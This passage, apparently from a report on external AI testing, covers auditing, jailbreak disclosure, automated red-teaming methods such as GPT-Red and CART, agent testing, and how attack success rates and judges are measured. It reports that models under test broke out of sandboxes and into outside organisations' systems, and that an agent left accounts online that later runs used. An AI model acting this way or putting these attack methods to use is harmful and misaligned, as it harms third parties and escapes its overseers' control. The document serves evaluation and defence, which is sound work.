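Google DeepMind now names its testers, and Meta reports far more outside testing than before. But three weeks is only 15 business days, so none of the periods given for 2026 reaches 20 business days. Much of this information comes from the companies themselves, and the longest period shows little about how much time most testers had, so the information is compatible with the complaints to Axios. Testing time has not shrunk for everyone, however, since the firms OpenAI hired to attack GPT-5.6 had more than a month. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, outside testing continued with that model in September 2026, when OpenAI published results from AISI and Apollo Research.

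The timing of the tests matters as well as their length. OpenAI's outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 after the company's staff had begun using it widely, while Meta's finished testing Muse Spark before its staff did so. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, long before release. The attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing supports starting outside tests earlier.

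### The case for auditing

Outside testers mostly examine the model and give much less scrutiny to the developer's own tests and decisions. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute looked at nine developers and found no mention of any of them hiring independent experts to review the developer's internal tests of dangerous capabilities.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They say that publishing more information would not be enough, because some details should stay confidential and others take an expert to interpret. An auditor could see the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on, much as financial auditors do.

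Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. Because AI products change so often, each audit would state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and would lapse when those conditions were no longer met.

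Deep access carries risks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, or leak a way around the safeguards. Testers may be able to work out a model's size and design from its output probabilities, and those who work for several developers could carry trade secrets between them. Supervising visitors takes staff time, and longer tests may delay a release. If the developer keeps changing the model during a month of testing, the results may not apply to the version it releases.

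Most of these problems have partial solutions. Developers can keep the model on their own servers, give testers temporary accounts and log everything the testers do. Developers can also limit access to the most sensitive documents to their own premises, and standard contracts would shorten negotiations. METR's six days at OpenAI show that outsiders can investigate sensitive material on site. The problem of delay is harder to solve, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

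Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Illinois's SB 315, which provides for annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, bars paying auditors based on the outcome of the audit.

### Legal protection and reporting jailbreaks

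Researchers who look for jailbreaks without permission usually break the developer's terms of use. A safe harbour is a promise, by a company or in law, not to punish people for good-faith research. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for researchers and auditors, provided that auditors follow established good practice. Existing safe harbours may not help, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which they accept security reports.

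In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Both have direct experience of the problem: Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and compares their safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

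In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it could produce instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google directs people to in-product feedback forms, which have no place to explain how a jailbreak works. Publishing the method on social media would let criminals use it before the company could respond.

OpenAI and Anthropic accept jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons through their bounty programmes, but only from people who sign an NDA. Anthropic's NDA bars them from revealing jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. Researchers may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Developers also decide for themselves how severe a reported problem is, often by unpublished criteria, and have a commercial reason to play it down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave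 suspect that some companies are reluctant to acknowledge reports at all because a written record could later help to prove negligence in a lawsuit.

Anthropic's handling of cyber jailbreaks is an exception. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 within days of its release because of a jailbreak. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after the problem had been dealt with. Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It does not pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, warn other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

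Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure. Another possible reason is that instructions for a biological weapon would remain dangerous even after Anthropic fixed the jailbreak that produced them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs should cover harmful answers and full prompts, but want researchers to be able to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. That would protect the dangerous details without hiding that the safeguards had failed.

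They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant authorities. It would help researchers publish after developers had a limited time to make repairs. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 academics released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the center, but its success depends on developers choosing to respond.

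## Automated red teaming

Automated red teaming uses software, usually another language model, to write attacks and judge the results. This lets a few people make far more attempts than they could type themselves, as the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence did when it attacked two Anthropic models hundreds of thousands of times. Automation also affects which failures testers find, because the program searches for attacks that score well under its scoring method.

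### The search loop

Most automated methods repeat four steps. One model proposes a test, the target responds, a judge scores the response, and the score guides the next proposal. Suppose the online shop has told its assistant never to write poetry, and wants to know whether customers can get a poem out of it anyway. The search could look like this:

```
goal = "the assistant writes a poem"
history = empty list

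repeat 200 times:
    test  = attacker(goal, history)    # propose a new message
    reply = target(test)               # the shop's assistant answers
    score = judge(goal, reply)         # 0 = no poem, 1 = a complete poem
    add (test, reply, score) to history

report every test that scored above 0.5
```

The attacker can read the history of attempts and scores before each new proposal, or the testers can use the scores to train it by reinforcement learning, which makes attempts like those that scored well more likely. The judge may be another model, or a few lines of ordinary code if the goal is as specific as obtaining a discount code. Judges make mistakes, and an attacker may learn to exploit those mistakes instead of finding attacks that work on the target.

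Perez and colleagues built an early version of this loop in 2022. They generated half a million questions by giving DeepMind's Gopher model the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and repeatedly having it continue the list. This first pass used no feedback. The team then tried giving the model examples of questions that had worked, fine-tuning it on them, and training it by reinforcement learning. Using different prompts and ways of checking the answers, they also found the chatbot giving out real hospital phone numbers as its own and repeating private text from its training data.

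### Why a search repeats itself

A search that rewards only success tends to keep finding the same failure. Once an attacking model has found a question that works most of the time, almost any untried question will score worse on average, so training pushes the model to repeat the one that works. This is how DeepMind's question-generating model came to generate so many questions about being invisible. A developer learns little from a thousand versions of one attack, and statistically they may count as a single trial.

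Perez and colleagues limited the problem by penalising the question writer for drifting too far from the model it started as. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied, and about as good at provoking the chatbot, as those of paid human adversaries. With a weaker penalty, it provoked more offensive answers but settled on the "invisible" pattern. MIT's *A faster, better way* describes another remedy, which is to give the attacker a "curiosity" reward for prompts unlike those it has already tried.

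*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits automated red teaming into two steps. First, a language model produces a long, varied list of goals for the attacker, with a yes-or-no question for judging each one. For example, if the goal is to make an assistant recommend exercise, the question is whether the reply urges daily exercise. The attacker model then trains on the whole list, and the answer to each goal's question forms part of its reward.

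An attacker can still use one trick for every goal, such as always asking for a satirical article. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it make several attacks in a row on the same goal, and rewarded each new attack for differing from the earlier ones:

novelty = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attack

To measure similarity, they turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They then removed the part of the embedding that reflected the goal, so that the rest mostly reflected style. The full reward multiplied four scores:

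reward = success × closeness to an example × novelty × brevity

Because the scores were multiplied, a successful attack that merely repeated an earlier one got a low total. The closeness score applied only to the first attack in a series. It kept that attack similar to a sample attack for the same goal, and because the samples differed between goals, so did the attacks. The brevity score was needed because the attacker could otherwise make its messages look original by padding them with random text.

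In the main experiment, attackers tried to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe answers. Higher diversity scores in the table mean more varied attacks. The results for trained attackers are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
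| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, one attack at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, series of attacks, reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method, in the last row, had a somewhat lower success rate but produced much more varied attacks. However, these rates count any answer that OpenAI's content filter flagged as a success. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks had achieved their assigned goals, the full method succeeded only about 3 per cent of the time. The filter supplied half of the success score, and the attacker had learned to elicit any answer the filter would flag.

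The method worked better in a second experiment, in which the attacker hid instructions in web pages and tool results. No general filter could assess these attacks, so the attacker aimed only for its assigned goals. The full method's attacks succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent without training, and were almost as diverse overall.

Diversity is hard to measure. Perez and colleagues used Self-BLEU, which measures how many sequences of words a question shares with other questions. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports coverage, meaning how many of six threat categories the search reached, and novelty, meaning how far an attack is from known ones. None of these measures shows how many separate weaknesses the attacks expose, which is what a developer most needs to know. Beutel and colleagues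 found that attacks produced by training with the curiosity reward looked fairly uniform to human readers, even though their diversity score seemed high.

Training an attacker against several models can also make its attacks more varied. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against many models at once, while training those models to resist it. In early experiments with a single model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An early version that faced nine models learned to look for the particular weaknesses of each, and an attack that worked on one did not always work on the others.

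### CART

Training an attacker takes a lot of computing power. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Microsoft Research that adapts during a test without training any model. A Challenger writes each test, the Target responds or acts, and a Judge decides whether the Target failed and, if so, how seriously.

In each round, CART chooses one of 12 kinds of risk and a strategy for testing it. It may also retrieve a case from an existing benchmark (a "seed") for the Challenger to adapt. After the Judge's verdict, CART saves the prompt, the response, the verdict, the score and the origin of the test, so a reviewer can trace how the search found each failure.

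CART mostly chooses which risk category to test by Thompson sampling, a standard way to divide effort among options of uncertain value. For each category, CART draws a random number from the distribution Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), where n is the number of tests so far and f is the number of failures. It then tests the category with the highest number. The draw averages 0.5 for a category with 5 failures in 10 tests, and about 0.08 for one with no failures in 10. It also averages 0.5 for an untested category, but varies more. The search therefore concentrates on known weaknesses but still returns to categories with little evidence.

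To discourage repetition, CART shows the Challenger short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five that revealed the highest risk. Each new test must differ from them in, for instance, its language, its format or the role the user plays. In one run of 99 rounds, the first 12 covered every category. The first failure came in round 13, and 58 of the last 87 rounds went to the two weakest categories.

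Zhang and colleagues compared CART with replaying stored benchmark prompts. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on three collections with 4,090 cases in total. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote CART's adaptive tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged both kinds of test. CART found a higher failure rate for every model that had a baseline. The gap was widest in the agent tests, where the stored prompts found almost no failures.

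"Failure" here includes refusing harmless requests and stating falsehoods with confidence, as well as helping with something dangerous. The adaptive tests also differed from the stored prompts in content, and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The comparison therefore supports using adaptive testing to find more failures, but it can't show which part of CART makes the difference.

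Zhang and colleagues warn that the failure rates they report describe what the search found and do not estimate how often models fail in deployment. Another of their experiments shows how much the rates depend on the search. Seven models took turns as Challenger and as Judge, in all 49 combinations, while the Target was always Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6's failure rate ranged from 0 to 5.5 per cent with stored prompts, depending on the Judge, and from 8.1 to 77.0 per cent with adaptive tests.

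The choice of Challenger accounted for 74 per cent of this variation, and the choice of Judge for 6 per cent. Kimi failed 57.8 per cent of tests on average when GPT-5.5 was the Challenger, and 12.7 per cent when Gemini was. Because each pair ran only once, the rest of the variation could come from how particular pairs worked together or from chance. Kimi's failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the Challenger.

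Longer runs do not remove this dependence. With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, failure rates hardly changed between 225 and 285 cases, but they settled at levels from 27.7 to 77.0 per cent, depending on the Judge.

### Testing agents

Suppose the shop lets its assistant issue refunds. A customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, and the assistant says no but sends the money anyway. A judge that reads only the reply would count this as a pass.

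The record of an agent test therefore has to include actions and their effects as well as text. For the shop, it has to contain every tool call, with the details the assistant supplied and the result it received, and the state of the order database before and after the test. A reviewer might need the tool results to see that a hidden instruction in a customer's email caused the refund, and would need the final state of the database to be sure that the refund went through.

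CART gives agents mock tools for email, files, databases and web access. These record each call and return a fixed answer, so a dangerous action has no effect outside the test. The testers also plant a canary, a harmless marker that shows whether the agent followed an instruction hidden in outside material. Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.5 ranked worse as agents than they had in the text-only tests, so a model's resistance in conversation is a poor guide to its behaviour with tools.

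An automated attacker also needs limits on what it may change, or it can succeed by altering something that no real attacker could reach. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red edit only one tool result, or a few files without special privileges. Automatic checks rejected any attack that broke these limits, and rejected attacks earned no reward.

Tests with imitation tools may miss what happens in a real product, so OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and to cancel another customer's order.

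### Keeping tests away from real systems

In 2026, several models under test acted on real systems belonging to outsiders. OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Nobody had noticed that the test machines had an open internet connection. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

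These incidents show that testers must check a test environment instead of trusting its description. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the models assumed that the real companies they found were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the environment turns out to have internet access.

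A task also needs a permitted solution. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to succeed. Those results are harder to interpret, though some agents went beyond the task even when their instructions were correct.

A person or program also has to watch the agent while it works. AISI discovered the problem only because its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Anthropic asks its partners to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and to stop any run that goes beyond the permitted limits.

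Stored records let testers find what they missed at the time. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it discovered them only in July, when it reviewed its transcripts. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search found a fourth incident. Transcripts can show how a model described its surroundings, but testers need network logs to establish which systems it contacted.

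The records should also show whether each run started from the same state. One of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Testers can't treat such runs as independent repetitions of one test.

### Automated and human testing compared

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found working attacks in 84 per cent of the scenarios from a 2025 competition, compared with 13 per cent for human red teamers. Both were attacking GPT-5.1. Part of GPT-Red's advantage probably came from being able to try attacks on the target and revise them. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to submit a single untested attack, and much better when it could experiment first.

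The human average may also understate what skilled people can do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners and people who send the same attack repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues say their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than humans at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) examines attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 security puzzles by attacking language models. People who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked by hand. But on some puzzles, successful manual attackers were about five times faster.

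The study doesn't prove that automation caused the higher success rate. People who can write attack scripts may already be more skilled. The researchers also classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so their comparison partly measures persistence. They recommend combining human creativity with automation, but people who mixed the two methods succeeded less often (63.1 per cent) than those who relied on automation alone (76.9 per cent). Perhaps people switched methods mainly when a puzzle was hard.

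**Resources.** Anthropic's early campaign paid crowdworkers about $1.50 per attack, not counting staff and computing. An automated attack needs no human labour once the system is running, and CART makes about three model calls per round. But building the attacker can take a lot of computing power. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Testers can also use ready-made tools. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) claim that their own company's agent, which plans and runs attacks from a plain-language description, cuts weeks of work to hours.

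**Coverage.** A program can test thousands of combinations of risk, language and format, which few human teams would have the patience to do. But its judge can detect only the failures that someone has specified. People and programs may also find different failures in the same area. In the DeepMind study, 36 per cent of the questions written by people were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 per cent of those from any automated method.

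**Novelty.** OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) said that automated testers often repeated known strategies or invented new ones that didn't work. That is less true now. An early version of GPT-Red found a kind of attack that was new to OpenAI, using text that resembles the target's own reasoning. Its success rate against GPT-5.1 reached 95 per cent or more. However, people had set the goal of the attack, and automated systems have shown much less ability to identify harms that nobody has thought of.

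**Repeatability.** Testers can save automated attacks and replay them on the next version of a model, but repeating the search for attacks may give different results. A fixed random seed makes CART's own choices repeatable, but not the answers of the models it uses. Trained attackers can vary even more. In Beutel and colleagues' experiment, the curiosity method had a success rate of 69 per cent, with a spread of 42 percentage points across three training runs. Human attacks are just as easy to save and replay, but a second human campaign would involve different people, or the same people with more experience.

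Developers can also train their models on automated attacks, which complicates later testing. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and the largest model in the family, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attempts to override its instructions. On harder attacks and unfamiliar scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks. A developer that trains a model against one attacker therefore needs a different attacker, human or automated, to test it.

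## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The success rates of GPT-Red, CART and human red teamers depend on what counts as a success and how many tries the attacker gets. Changing either can raise or lower a model's attack success rate (ASR) even if the model stays the same.

### What the rate measures

To measure an ASR for its assistant, the online shop needs a rule for success, a judge, a rule for combining repeated attempts at the same goal, and a distribution of goals, meaning what attackers want and how often. Perhaps half want the discount code, 30 per cent want a refund they are not owed, and the rest want another customer's address.

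Let g be a goal drawn from the distribution, and let r be any of the responses to K attempts at it. The success rule s(r, g) equals 1 if the response really achieves the goal and 0 if it does not. If one success in K attempts is enough, the shop wants to know:

α = probability that s(r, g) = 1 for at least one of the K responses

Chouldechova and colleagues call α the attack success probability. Testers can't observe it directly, because they have only a sample of goals and a judge, J, that sometimes gets the rule wrong. They report an estimate instead:

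ASR = goals with J(r, g) = 1 for at least one response ÷ goals tested

Despite its name, this rate counts successful goals, not successful attacks. If the shop tries 20 goals ten times each, and 6 of the 200 attempts succeed on 4 different goals, the ASR is 20 per cent, although only 3 per cent of the attempts worked. Some organisations publish the second kind of figure. Gray Swan reports successes per message for its November competition, but for its tests of chemical and biological safeguards it reports the chance of success within one attempt, which may involve several messages. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on those tests, 1.4 per cent for chemical misuse and 2.9 per cent for biological misuse, therefore cannot be compared with rates from the competition.

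Chouldechova and colleagues found several other quantities that researchers call an ASR, including these:

| Variant | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One-shot | How often does a single response achieve the goal? |
| Top-1 of K responses | How often does at least one of K responses achieve the goal? |
| Top-1 of a set of attacks | How often does at least one attack in the set achieve the goal? |
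| Best single attack | What share of the goals does the most successful attack achieve on its own? |

Researchers use these names inconsistently, and "Top-1" can refer to either of the last two. Some researchers score an attack on the goals they used to develop it, and others score it on new ones. An attack usually looks stronger on the goals it was developed for.

### Repeated attempts

If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that K independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is:

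1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works once in a hundred tries has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 39 per cent in 50 and 98 per cent in 392. Testers can therefore raise a Top-1 rate, which counts an attack as successful if any attempt works, by making more attempts.

The formula applies to a single goal with a constant p, and it can mislead when p is an average over many goals. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an example from Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Arena gave 735 dangerous requests to 15 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model worked as an agent and received every request five times. On average, the models complied in about 15 per cent of runs, but they complied at least once with 28.8 per cent of the requests.

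The weakest model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2 per cent of runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, about 95 per cent of requests would have succeeded at least once in five runs, but only 68.3 per cent did. This is probably because the model was more likely to comply with some requests than others. Repeating a request makes little difference if a model nearly always complies with it or nearly always refuses it.

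Two models with the same attack success rate for single attempts can have very different rates when the attacker keeps trying. Suppose each attempt on the first model has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, whatever the goal, while attempts on the second always succeed for a tenth of the goals and never for the rest. After ten attempts at each goal, the attacker will have achieved about 65 per cent of the goals with the first model and still 10 per cent with the second.

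Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the temperature of two Llama 2 models. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. The one-shot rate stayed at about 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures reduced the chance of success for many requests, but more of the others went from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

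The number of attempts, K, used to calculate the success rate should depend on the threat model. An attacker running a downloaded model at home is limited only by the cost of running it, so a large K makes sense. If a company closes accounts after a few suspicious messages, a rate based on hundreds of attempts would overstate what an attacker with one account could do, though not what someone with many accounts could do.

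### Comparing two rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate (measurement validity). A large sample guarantees neither condition, because it reduces only the error due to chance.

Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who tested a new jailbreaking method against an established one on a Llama 2 model. The new method succeeded on 89 per cent of the requests and the old one on 31 per cent. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The old method refined its attack over 500 steps and then generated only one response. With 392 responses, even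 a request that works once in a hundred tries is almost certain to succeed at least once.

The reanalysis compares this to judging two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other. It does not show that the old method is better. To find out which is better, the researchers could have tried 392 of the attacks the old method produced along the way and counted a success if any worked.

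Repeating a request unchanged can also work about as well as much more elaborate methods. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88 per cent on the same model, also with about 50 tries per request. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. If a jailbreak gets many tries, its inventors ought to show that it works better than simply repeating the request.

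The 160 requests also illustrate a failure of measurement validity. They were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Several asked only whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign materials. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80 per cent in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and took this as a sign that OpenAI's ban was not working, but the models may have been answering mostly harmless questions.

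Failure rates are also hard to compare between categories of harm, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. If a model fails more often on adult content than on crime, the requests about adult content may simply have been easier to get answered.

### How the judge's errors change the rate

A judge can miss a real success or mistake a failure for a success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per goal, real successes make up a share α of the responses, and the judge recognises TPR × α. Failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge adds FPR × (1 − α) of them by mistake. On average, then:

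expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose a model really fails on 5 per cent of goals, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.0475 = 0.0925

The reported rate is 9.25 per cent, nearly twice the true rate of 5 per cent, and just over half of the apparent successes are mistakes. If the developer then improves the model so that it fails on 1 per cent of goals, the reported rate falls to 5.85 per cent. The reported rate drops by little more than a third while the true rate drops by four-fifths, because the judge's false positives make up a larger share of the apparent successes as the model becomes safer.

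A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This works only if the error rates apply to the responses in question, and they may differ from model to model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, but the expected measured ASRs are 46 and 60 per cent. For the first model, the judge correctly flags 76 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failed ones. For the second, it correctly flags 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent. In practice, two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's particular way of declining as compliance, an error they rarely made with other models.

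Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to err. If a judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one response in about 92 per cent of batches of 50 harmless responses. A model that never gave a harmful response could therefore have an attack success rate of 92 per cent.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that false positives from automated judges inflate published results. It compares the verdicts of four judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to several kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. False positives especially inflated the results of attacks that generate many candidate responses, up to 10,000 per request.

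In this test, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, so the four judges would presumably have done better on a full set of responses. Still, the doubtful responses determine the ASR of a model that usually refuses.

The same researchers correct an ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of apparent successes that are real. In the example above, precision is about 49 per cent, so the correction reduces the ASR from 9.25 per cent to 4.5 per cent. This is much closer to the true 5 per cent, but slightly too low because the correction does not add back the successes that the judge missed.

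*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two collections of responses with human labels. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3 per cent of the first collection and 95.2 per cent of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8 and 3.9 per cent. The creators of JADES also built the first collection, but JADES came top on the second as well.

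Accuracy alone can make a judge look better than it is. On the second collection, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5 per cent accurate, but more than a third of the responses it marked as successes were failures. Only 73 of the 330 responses were real successes, so the judge could be right most of the time just by recognising failures.

### Eight judges on the same responses

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction to find out where researchers get their definitions of success. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate (ASR), but only five developed their own definition of harmfulness. Another 23 gave no definition, 23 borrowed one from earlier work and 18 left the definition to the model that did the judging (some papers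 used more than one approach). The working definition of harm therefore often came from a classifier or prompt that somebody else had written.

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by keeping the responses fixed and changing only the judge. They used 520 harmful requests from a widely used collection and ran two attacks on two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which produced 2,080 responses. One attack, GCG, automatically searches for text to add to the request. The other alters the model's internal workings so that it rarely refuses.

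They then applied eight judges from the papers they had reviewed. The simplest looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as a success. Three are classifiers, and four are prompts that ask GPT-4o for a verdict. The first author also labelled all 1,040 GCG responses by hand and found 48 successes. The table shows the ASRs for GCG and how often each judge disagreed with the hand labels.

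| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria for harm | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
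| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The rates range from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. All eight judges rejected 918 of the responses and accepted 10. They disagreed only on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. A judge can also produce a plausible overall rate while misclassifying many individual responses. OpenAI Moderation's rate of 5.6 per cent was close to the annotator's 4.6 because its misses and false alarms largely cancelled out, but only 13 of the 58 responses it counted as successes matched the annotator's labels.

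Two automated judges gave opposite results on whether Llama 2 or Llama 3 was more vulnerable. Under the HarmBench classifier, attacks succeeded more often against Llama 2 (4.4 per cent) than Llama 3 (1.9 per cent). Under OpenAI Moderation, they succeeded more often against Llama 3 (7.7 per cent) than Llama 2 (3.5 per cent). The human labels showed little difference between the models. HarmBench missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, 32 of which contained refusal phrases. It classifies the response without the request, and most of these refusals concerned bombs or other weapons.

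Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study with a larger reversal. A rule-based judge gave a jailbreak a success rate of 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 per cent on Haiku and 36 per cent on Sonnet.

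The second attack's success rate was higher than GCG's under all eight judges, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A ranking based on a gap that large is probably reliable whichever judge produced it, but one based on a gap of two or three points may not be.

One person did all the labelling, so the judges' "misses" and "false alarms" are disagreements with that annotator. Wan and colleagues wrote the criterion after a pilot and fixed it before the main labelling, and the annotator did not see the judges' verdicts. Those precautions help with consistency, but there is no second set of labels to show how often another careful reader would have disagreed. The labels were also limited by what the annotator knew. Someone who programs can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. There were only 48 successes, so labelling a few responses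 differently would noticeably change the judges' scores.

The annotator did not influence the differences between the judges, so the range of 1.9 to 7.7 per cent does not depend on the annotator's judgement. The range may differ in other settings, because the experiment used English requests from one collection and two models that are now old. It also ran Llama Guard 3 without its official list of hazards. The HarmBench classifier did well in Mu's comparison but missed 21 of the 48 successes here, so a judge that performs well on one set of responses may not perform well on another.

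### Compliance, harm and severity

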